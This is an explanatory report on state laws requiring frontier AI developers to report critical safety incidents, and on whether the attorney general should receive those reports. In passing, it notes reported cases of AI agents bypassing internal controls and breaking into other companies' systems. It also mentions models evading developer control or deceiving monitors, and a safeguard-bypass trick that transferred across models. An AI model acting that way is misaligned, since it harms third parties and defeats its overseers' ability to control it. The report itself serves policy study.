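# Reporting frontier AI safety incidents to a state attorney general

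## What is a safety incident report, and why might an attorney general receive it?

A safety incident report is a notice in which a company tells a public office that one of its products has caused serious harm, or could have. Airlines, drug makers and car manufacturers in the United States have long filed such reports. Between September 2025 and July 2026 the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws that put a similar duty on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define the term with a short list of events, most of which involve a death, an injury or losses on a very large scale.

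The report can be brief. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of the three laws. It requires the reporting form to include four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event arose from the company's own internal use of the model. New York and Illinois copied the list. The receiving office, meaning the public body that collects and reads the reports, may add questions. But the required items don't include the cause of the event or what the developer has done about it, so a reader who wants to know will usually have to ask the company.

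Legislators in all three states have had to decide who should receive these reports. Each time, one option was the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can take a company to court.

### Who has to report

The three legislatures defined a frontier model in almost the same way, as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on a broad body of data and designs for general use, like the models behind chatbots. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by training an older model further.

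A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. The duty to report can therefore start before anyone outside the company has used the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but in California and New York the attorney general can seek the civil penalty only from large developers that fail to report. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model big enough to make it a frontier developer must report, but faces no civil penalty under either act if it doesn't.

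Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that California's legislators drew on for SB 53, notes the advantage that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and so knows early that the law will apply. But outsiders can hardly check the figure without a way to monitor the developer's computers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of model and developer.

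The last definition is the one that sets the scale of the whole scheme. A risk is catastrophic if it is both material and foreseeable, and if it involves a frontier model playing a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, by doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
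- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm has to come from a single incident, so many small harms spread over a year are not a catastrophic risk. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The legislatures also excluded risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

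### What a report is for

One use of these reports is emergency response. The California Legislature justified reporting in SB 53 partly because it lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrowed the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". That wording may be more accurate, since ordinary reports are too slow for emergencies. A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to file one. All three laws have a separate, faster route for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority can be different from the office that receives ordinary reports.

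A second use of incident reports is learning. Models from different companies often share weaknesses, so a report from one developer can warn the rest. Bommasani and colleagues point to research in which a trick for getting round one model's safeguards also worked on many others. The most valuable reports for this purpose may concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because they arrive before serious harm occurs. Public collections rarely include them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection of more than 2,000 reports, was limited to tangible harms from systems already in use.

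Incident reports can also help an attorney general enforce the law. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk, and they must not mislead the public about that risk. An incident report can be the first sign that a company has broken one of these rules, and it gives investigators a date and an event to start from.

These uses can conflict. An emergency planner wants the news within hours, even if half of it turns out to be wrong. Engineers at other companies want a candid account that includes the embarrassing details. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers review every sentence, which makes the report slower and less candid. Aviation has one solution. Pilots and others can send confidential safety reports to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, so the people who collect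 the reports do not work for the regulator.

### The California Report's case for reporting

The California Report contains the fullest argument behind SB 53. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, its most disputed provisions included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. The final report came out in June 2025, while the legislature was working on SB 53, and took no position on any particular bill.

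Bommasani and colleagues use the medical term "adverse event reporting" for a system that collects mandatory and voluntary reports of harmful or unexpected events. Their central premise is that a developer sees how its model behaves in testing, inside the company and in customers' hands, while a government office mostly sees what the developer chooses to publish. In the summer of 2026, for example, news of two sets of incidents came from the developers themselves. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models at three companies during cybersecurity tests.

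The California Report argues from that premise that if the law defines a reportable event by its harm, regulators can learn of dangers nobody thought to list beforehand. It adds that companies that have to report problems may fix them sooner, and that a common format lets officials spot patterns across developers. It also describes the burden as modest compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company only has to file when something has gone wrong.

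The authors also recommend combining mandatory reports from developers, who hold the most important information, with voluntary reports from users. Neither group sees everything. After the July incident, for example, outside researchers identified further events that they linked to OpenAI's agents. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, already takes mandatory and voluntary reports through a single web portal. The three state laws only partly follow this model. Any member of the public can file a report, but the receiving office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

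The premise of the case for incident reporting seems hard to dispute, but the promised benefits rest mostly on experience in other fields, and the paper acknowledges the problems there. Compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. In the paper's view, reporting works best where companies and regulators want the same thing or where the rules give companies some protection for coming forward. The paper also cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. That figure is less alarming here because CISA's scheme covers critical infrastructure across the country, while only a small number of companies train frontier models. The lasting problem is more likely to be finding staff who can understand the reports.

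The paper recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and then widening or revising the criteria as evidence comes in. California's legislators followed the advice to start narrow but mostly did not provide for later revision. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers what counts as a frontier model or developer, but not what counts as a critical safety incident.

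### Why an attorney general

In most states, including these three, voters elect the attorney general, so the attorney general does not depend on the governor for the job. The office represents the state in court and brings civil suits on its behalf, which can end in penalties or a court order to change a practice. Much of this work is consumer protection under state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Before filing suit, an attorney general can usually issue investigative subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The office also routinely receives complaints through web forms and hotlines. Under SB 53, for example, certain safety employees of AI companies can use an existing state whistleblower hotline to report dangers.

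Emergency agencies and specialist regulators could also receive reports, but their work differs from an attorney general's. An emergency agency, such as the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), prepares for disasters and coordinates the response. It is used to handling urgent calls and confidential threat information, but it does not normally police companies and cannot sue for the penalties in SB 53. A specialist regulator supervises one industry over many years, writes detailed rules for it and hires people who know it. New York chose an office of this kind to receive reports, inside its Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. Large frontier developers have to pay the office's costs.

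There is a decent argument for having the attorney general read every report, including those an emergency agency would use for response or a regulator for learning, not just those useful for enforcement. The reports contain little detail, and the attorney general can compel a company to supply the rest. The office also has powers that do not depend on any AI statute. Bommasani and colleagues make the more general point that existing legal authority can address many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers. For example, a company that hid a known danger from its customers might have broken consumer protection law whether or not the event met the definition of a critical safety incident.

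The main weakness of an attorney general's office as a recipient is its lack of technical knowledge. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the ability to keep sensitive information secure, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and independence. An attorney general's office arguably has the legal authority and, where voters choose its head, some independence. But it employs mainly lawyers and investigators, so it would have to hire or borrow people who can tell a serious loss of control from an ordinary software fault. An emergency agency has the same problem. Kolt and colleagues were thinking of national bodies, and they suggested that different offices might receive different kinds of information.

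Bill drafters have repeatedly chosen the attorney general to receive safety reports. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 made the attorney general the receiving office. In New York, the final text has the new financial services office receive developers' safety reports "instead of the AG", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Two Illinois bills, other than the one that became law, also chose the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have had the attorney general set up the reporting channel for developers and the public, and its *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), House Bill 4799, would have had developers report their critical safety incidents to the same office.

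### Where things stand in December 2026

Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behavior. Companies must disclose some events under other rules, such as cyber incidents that matter to investors or breaches that expose personal data, but an alarming test result may not trigger any of these rules.

Three states have enacted reporting duties for frontier developers, the same three as in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey from October. In none of them is the attorney general the only receiving office for developers' incident reports:

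- In California the reports go to Cal OES. The attorney general is one of the recipients to whom safety employees can turn with protection from retaliation, and is the only official who can sue for penalties.
- In New York they go to the office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them on to the attorney general.
- In Illinois, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and both must review what they receive.

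Connecticut has adopted similar protections for employees who raise concerns, according to a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending when CSIS surveyed the field in June 2026. Only California's reporting duty is in force so far. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of the Illinois act, including incident reporting, takes effect the same day.

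## How was California's attorney general meant to run the reporting system?

California legislators twice planned to have AI developers report safety incidents to the attorney general. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered this in one sentence. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was much more detailed. Under it, the attorney general would run a reporting channel, read the reports, write a yearly summary and have the power to change which companies had to report.

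### SB 1047: a report within 72 hours

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required a developer to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A company with a well-founded suspicion therefore could not wait until its engineers had confirmed it to report it.

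An event counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to involve one of these:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, leak, misuse or escape of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work;
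- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm.

Nobody had to be hurt, so the attorney general would have received reports of near misses as well as disasters.

The bill did not specify what a report had to contain, gave the public no way to file one and did not require the attorney general to do anything on receiving one. Developers also had to send the attorney general a redacted copy of their safety plan, a redacted audit report and a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The attorney general could demand the unredacted plan and audit. With these documents, an investigator could have checked an incident against what the company had earlier written about the dangers of the same model. SB 53 dropped most of this. It required developers to publish their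 safety plans instead, and gave the attorney general no express right to see the parts that a developer redacted.

### The channel in the July 2025 draft

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it on July 8, 2025, to add incident reporting, a few weeks after the California Report came out. The fullest account of the draft is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the committee's July 16 hearing.

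The attorney general's first task was to set up a single mechanism through which large developers and members of the public could report a critical safety incident. The form required the same items as the enacted law's form, except for the question about internal use, which legislators added later. A company with lawyers could complete it easily, but it would be harder for a member of the public, who would have to know the legal definition to explain why an event met it.

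The draft required only "large developers" to report. The July 8 text defined them solely by the computing threshold that the enacted law also uses. To spare start-ups, the committee then added a requirement of more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum while the bill was pending, found only two companies publicly known to meet both conditions, OpenAI and xAI. The draft therefore covered fewer companies than the enacted law, which requires every frontier developer to report, whatever its revenue. But it went further than the enacted law in requiring large developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including ones well below the computing threshold.

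The California draft gave a large developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours, as did the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025. The draft also lacked SB 1047's rule that the reporting period starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer might have argued that it had not discovered an incident until it finished its own investigation, which could have delayed the report considerably.

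The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, so the deadline should allow for an investigation. This seems a weak objection to the form, which does not ask for the cause of an incident. It is a stronger objection to the duty to explain why the incident qualifies, since a developer may need weeks to work out whether a model deceived its monitors or merely malfunctioned. The September version of the bill addressed this by letting a developer amend its report after filing it.

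The trade groups also objected that a developer can't report what happens in systems it does not control. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model, and the original developer may never learn what they do with it. *SB 53 FAQs* says that the bill would not penalize a developer for failing to report an incident it could not have known about. The wording supports this, because the reporting deadline started when the developer discovered the incident. But a developer that did learn of an incident involving someone else's modified version would have had to decide whether the incident "pertained" to its own model, and the draft gave no guidance on how to decide.

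### Which reports the attorney general had to read

This draft required the attorney general to review developers' reports but made review of the public's reports optional, and the enacted law kept that distinction. The committee did not explain it, but the likely reason is volume. Two companies reporting a handful of grave events would create little work for the office, whereas anyone could use the public form.

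The duty to review reports was limited. The draft did not define a review, set a deadline for one, or require the attorney general to reply, investigate or record a conclusion. A developer could be confident of little more than that someone would read its report, and a member of the public who submitted one did not have even that assurance.

The committee added an annual summary, which was to cover incidents that the attorney general had reviewed. Since the office could choose not to read a report from the public, it could also leave that report out of the summary without even counting it.

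*SB 53 FAQs* describes the attorney general as having three sources of information about developers: incident reports, tips from employees and, from 2030, summaries of yearly independent audits. The office might therefore have received both an incident report and an employee's account of the same event. The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight more staff for its duties under the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

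### What the committee changed on July 16

Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing. Four of them changed where information about an incident would go, and how fast.

The July 8 text required developers to report every incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it, whether it was an attack in progress or a data theft from the month before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted this deadline with New York's 72 hours and said law enforcement was better equipped than the attorney general to respond quickly to an imminent threat. The amendment therefore added a separate requirement to notify the police or another suitable authority of imminent danger within 24 hours, but left the 15-day deadline for ordinary reports to the attorney general unchanged. All three enacted state laws have kept the 24-hour notice.

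This division of labor was sensible, but the draft did not require the developer to copy the attorney general on the emergency notice, or the police to forward it. As a result, the attorney general could have been among the last officials in California to hear of a serious incident.

The second amendment concerned capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The committee wanted developers to include them in their published safety plans, and quoted documents in which two companies already discussed theirs. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee also made reaching a threshold for the first time a critical safety incident in its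 own right, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days.

Of the four amendments, the one on threshold reports would have most changed what the attorney general received. The other events on the draft's list were failures or harms, such as stolen weights or a model deceiving its developer. A threshold report could be due even when everything had gone to plan, and the state would have learned that a dangerous ability existed before anyone misused it. But each developer wrote its own thresholds, so a company that set several cautious ones would have reported more often than a company that set a single high one. This would have put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Google would have had to report only if its safety plan treated the early warning level as a threshold for a dangerous capability. The wording also left unclear whether a second model reaching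 the same level counted as a "first time". Legislators had removed threshold reports from the bill by September 5.

The two remaining amendments dealt with what the attorney general would do with a report after reading it. The committee noted that under the bill as it stood, only the attorney general would have seen the reports, and officials who could act on a danger might have missed it. The committee therefore allowed, but did not require, the attorney general to send reports to the governor, the Legislature and appropriate state agencies. The amended text added the federal government to that list.

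The committee also required the attorney general to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report, starting on January 1, 2027. The report would contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents, employees' reports and audit summaries that the office had reviewed. The attorney general had to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

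That yearly summary was the main way the public, or an engineer at a rival company, would have learned anything from an incident. The amendments exempted the incident reports from California's public records law, on the ground that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and other developers were not on the list of recipients. It's doubtful that outsiders would have learned much from the summary. The committee promised that the summary would not reveal which developer a report concerned, but with two known companies in the scheme, almost any useful detail might have identified one of them.

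The committee also filled in the penalties, which the July 8 text had left blank. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, and a first offender could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. For example, a company that had overlooked the 15-day deadline could avoid it by filing the late report within those 30 days. The maximum rose to $100,000 if the violation was either knowing or seriously dangerous, and to $1 million if it was both. A repeat violation that was both carried a maximum of $10 million.

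### A worked example: the bioweapon

The committee's example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Suppose the July 2025 draft were law and a large developer discovered this on the morning of March 1, 2027, with people in imminent danger.

| When | Who hears about it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| By the morning of March 2 | The police, the FBI or another suitable agency | That the incident has happened; the draft did not list the contents of an emergency notice |
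| By March 16 | The attorney general | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description |
| After that, if the attorney general chooses | The governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government | The report itself |
| Around January 2028 | The Legislature and the governor | Anonymized information, combined with that from other incidents |

The 24-hour notice depended on whether the risk was imminent, even in a case involving a bioweapon. If the police had already arrested the customer and seized the material, the developer could have decided that no imminent risk remained and made only the 15-day report. The developer would have made that judgment alone, in the first hours, with little information. A cautious company would presumably have called the police anyway.

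By March 16 the emergency would be over, or others would be handling it. The attorney general's job would have been to find out how the model came to help, whether the company had followed its published safety plan, and who else in government needed to know. The three items on the form would have provided little of that information.

Suppose a university researcher had seen the same customer boasting online and reported it through the public channel on February 20. The draft did not require the attorney general's office to check public reports for signs of an emergency, so it could have read the report immediately or never read it at all. The 24-hour duty applied only to large developers.

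The committee's example may not have met the committee's own definition of a critical safety incident. Before anyone was hurt, a bioweapon plot involved no stolen weights, no deception by the model and, arguably, no "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk. It was most likely to qualify as the first crossing of a capability threshold, since the draft listed helping with a biological weapon as a dangerous capability. But if the developer had reported that threshold months earlier, a strict reader could have concluded that the plot itself was not reportable. The 24-hour duty would not have applied either, because it covered only critical safety incidents. The committee plainly meant the case to count, and a court might well have agreed, but a company's lawyers could have taken some of the 24 hours to decide whether it did.

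SB 1047's definition would have worked better here. An incident counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties, as using a model without authorization to help make a bioweapon does. The attorney general would have heard about it by March 4. But SB 1047 had no separate duty to warn the police, so the attorney general would have had to recognize the emergency and alert them.

The penalties show that the committee cared most about knowing violations that put lives at risk. A developer that knowingly kept the plot to itself would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the $100 million in revenue that brought a company into the scheme. If the developer had told the police in time but unknowingly missed the March 16 deadline, it would probably have had 30 days to file without a penalty, provided it was a first violation.

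### The power to redefine "large developer"

Only large developers had to report. The July 2025 draft let the attorney general update the definition of "large developer" by regulation on or before January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and so change which developers had to report.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for wanting a definition that the attorney general could change. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models. Computing power might also stop being a good proxy for danger. The attorney general could therefore have changed the threshold or replaced computing power with another measure, such as what a model can do.

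When changing the definition of which developers were covered, the attorney general had to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to take input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. The definition was also supposed to be simple, and to allow developers to work out early whether they were covered and outsiders to check. These aims would have made it hard to switch to a measure based on a model's abilities, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has built and tested it.

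The new definition could cover only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the attorney general concluded that a smaller company, or one well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a report with a proposal and wait for a new law. The attorney general could have changed who had to report, but not the list of incidents, the deadline or the contents of a report.

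Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would instead have updated the computing thresholds each year, with approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models that included experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. SB 53's drafters avoided creating a new body by giving the job to the attorney general, but this left a technical decision to a legal office.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned against giving "unfettered or unchecked authority" to an office without expertise in the subject. They also complained that the power was too narrow, because it tied the law to a developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a smaller developer could build a model as capable, and potentially as risky, as those of the largest firms. The first complaint is overstated, given the list of factors and the ban on reaching smaller companies. The second is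 stronger, because the attorney general might have learned of a danger at a small company, for example from a member of the public, and been unable to bring that company into the reporting system without new legislation. Fixing that would have meant giving the attorney general more discretion, which the trade groups also feared.

They also correctly noted that the committee described the attorney general as required to update the definition, but the text used the word "may". An attorney general could therefore have left the definition unchanged for five years.

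The attorney general kept the rulemaking power until the last two weeks of the session. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, the September 2 text still let the attorney general receive the reports and write regulations. Amendments on September 5 removed the rulemaking power and sent the reports to Cal OES instead. In an analysis for its September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the loss of the rulemaking power among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Wiener told the hearing that the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders and the governor's administration, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which replaced the attorney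 general's regulations, have no effect unless the Legislature passes another bill.

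## Which offices receive the reports under the laws now enacted?

All three states made an office under the governor the main recipient of reports, but they differ in how much reaches the attorney general.

### California: Cal OES

The amendments of September 5, 2025, redirected the reports from the attorney general to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) but kept most of the procedure. Under the reporting section of SB 53, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must set up a reporting channel, review developers' reports and summarize them once a year, as the attorney general would have had to do under the July 2025 draft.

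The attorney general still receives the reports from safety employees and must summarize them separately each year. The July 2025 draft would have covered both employee and company reports in one document. Now an engineer's warning and the company's report of the same event will go into summaries by different offices, with names removed, and a legislator may not be able to tell that they describe the same event.

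Cal OES receives reports of critical safety incidents through a secure website, which also accepts large developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES page that links to the site, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, through which Cal OES also enrolls public bodies in a network for sharing cyber threat information. This suggests that the reports will go to cybersecurity staff rather than to people who plan for floods and wildfires. Cybersecurity staff would be well placed to assess a theft of model weights, but less so a case in which a model helped someone make a pathogen.

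The 15-day deadline and the 24-hour emergency notice stayed the same. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that has alerted the police must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days. The law's wording is less clear because it makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company might argue that calling the police was enough. The committee's reading makes more sense, because otherwise Cal OES might never receive reports of the most urgent incidents.

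### Internal use and confidentiality

The September amendments also added the form's question about internal use. Developers often use a model themselves, for example to write software or run experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. The committee pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, while the required transparency reports cover only released models.

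Large frontier developers must send Cal OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments, but amendments replaced that requirement with the summaries.

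The access rule covers "any reports related to internal use", which is broad enough to include an incident report from a developer that answered yes to the new question on the form. If Cal OES reads the rule that way, a yes answer will limit how many people in the agency can see the report. Fewer people would then be checking reports of internal-use incidents, which outsiders are the least likely to notice.

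Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which journalists and others can request government documents. A developer can still publish its own account, but a journalist who asks Cal OES how a company described an incident can expect a refusal.

Cal OES may forward incident reports to the same recipients as the attorney general could have under the draft, including "appropriate state agencies". The attorney general's department presumably counts as one of those, but Cal OES is not required to send it reports, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before forwarding any report. This makes enforcement harder, because the attorney general's staff would need to know which reports Cal OES has received before suing a large developer for failing to report.

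The quarterly summaries are even harder for the attorney general to get, because the reporting section does not include them among the documents Cal OES may forward. If a company described a weakness in its March summary and that weakness caused an incident in May, the attorney general might get the incident report from Cal OES but would probably have to demand the summary from the company.

The section still allows "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" to transmit incident reports, although developers no longer send any to the attorney general. The wording looks like a leftover from the July 2025 draft, but it shows that the drafters did not rule out the attorney general holding such reports.

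### Why the reports moved to Cal OES

The public record contains little explanation for the move. The committee's September list of concessions to opponents includes the loss of the attorney general's rulemaking power but not the transfer of the reports.

The committee's discussion of incident reporting does not explain the transfer either. The committee presents the Cal OES channel as a way to follow the California Report's advice to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, but the attorney general's channel would have done that too. The closest thing to an explanation is Senator Wiener's remark that the amendments followed work with stakeholders and the governor's administration, but he was speaking about the amendments as a whole.

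Any explanation beyond that is inference. The evidence suggests that legislators did not choose an emergency agency to get a faster response. They kept the 15-day deadline. In July the committee had argued that the police were better equipped than the attorney general to act quickly, and in September it argued that the police were better equipped than Cal OES to do so.

Lack of expertise is a somewhat better explanation, but trade groups had raised it as an objection to the attorney general's power to write regulations, which is a different job from reading reports. Legislators also let the office keep the employees' reports, which may be just as technical.

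Two other explanations fit the record better. The first is that the same amendments created the confidential internal-use summaries. Cal OES already protects information about cyber threats, so it was a natural place to keep them, and sending the incident reports there too would have been convenient. The second is that Cal OES is part of the governor's office, while the attorney general is elected separately. The governor's administration took part in the negotiations, and its staff might well have preferred that the reports go to the governor's office, though nobody involved appears to have said so publicly.

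Legislators may also have chosen an office that does not sue so that companies would report more candidly. If so, the law only partly serves that aim, because Cal OES can give any report to the attorney general.

### New York: from the attorney general to a new office

The role of New York's attorney general changed with each version of the RAISE Act. An early version on the New York State Senate's website required incident reports to go only to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The division had to show a report to the attorney general on request, but this right was weak because the attorney general would not know to ask about an incident without having heard of it.

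The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report each safety incident to both the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers that they would amend it. Lawmakers introduced the follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the 2025 text, replaced it with one modeled on SB 53, and postponed the effective date to January 1, 2027.

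According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, shortly before the postponement. If these dates are right, New York's requirement to report to the attorney general was formally in effect for eight days.

Under the amended act, the reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. As in California, the reason for taking them away from the attorney general is hard to document. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a passage from the signing memo in which the governor promised reports "to the state" within 72 hours without naming an office.

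The attorney general has a stronger position in New York than in California. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of state law that sets out the procedure, requires the new office to "consider transmitting" incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, "as appropriate", but the office can decide against it. California's forwarding rule leaves out the summaries. The New York section also exempts any forwarded copy from the state's freedom of information law, so sharing a report does not expose it to requests under that law.

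### The 72-hour deadline in New York

The deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the act, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Fisher Phillips. It stayed at 72 hours, but the parties also had to settle when that period begins.

In the passage of the signing memo that Berman and Oberfield quote, the reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That would have let a company postpone its deadline by delaying the determination. Under the final text, the period can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

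Because the two starting points are joined by "or", a company could argue that a report filed within 72 hours of its final determination is on time, even if its engineers had been fairly sure for weeks. A court would probably reject this argument. A company almost always has a reasonable belief before it reaches a firm conclusion, so the reasonable-belief starting point would be useless if the company could always choose the later one.

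### The office and the RAISE Portal

The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It has had little time to prepare. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the reporting duty begins (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for running a reporting system, but the office will also need people who can judge what went wrong inside a model.

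DIGIT opened the RAISE Portal, its website for developers, on November 10, 2026. For now the portal is for registration, which large frontier developers must complete by January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says the portal is behind a login. The post also quotes the Department of Financial Services as promising that the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect.

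Registration should make the incident reports easier to use, because DIGIT will know whom to call when a report lacks detail. The amended act, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires a large developer to disclose its owners, the addresses of its offices in the state, and three contacts, who must answer inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. DIGIT must also publish a list of registered companies, without the contact details.

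Smaller frontier developers must report incidents even though they do not have to register, so DIGIT's first contact with one could be a report of a serious incident. News coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, describes the act as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

DIGIT has broader powers over the content of reports than Cal OES does. It can write regulations to carry out the act, and it may consider requiring more information from developers, including what happened after an incident. That information could fill the form's gaps about causes and repairs. SB 53's reporting section lets Cal OES issue regulations only to accept a federal rule as a substitute. Developers also need DIGIT's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas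 in California the developer decides.

*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Letitia James, New York's attorney general, announced a unit for AI enforcement on November 17, 2026. The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit is the obvious place for DIGIT to send reports, but both offices were still hiring that autumn, and how well this works will depend largely on whether they settle early which reports DIGIT should forward.

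### Illinois: two recipients

Illinois enacted roughly the reporting arrangement that New York had given up. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to both the attorney general and IEMA-OHS, the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

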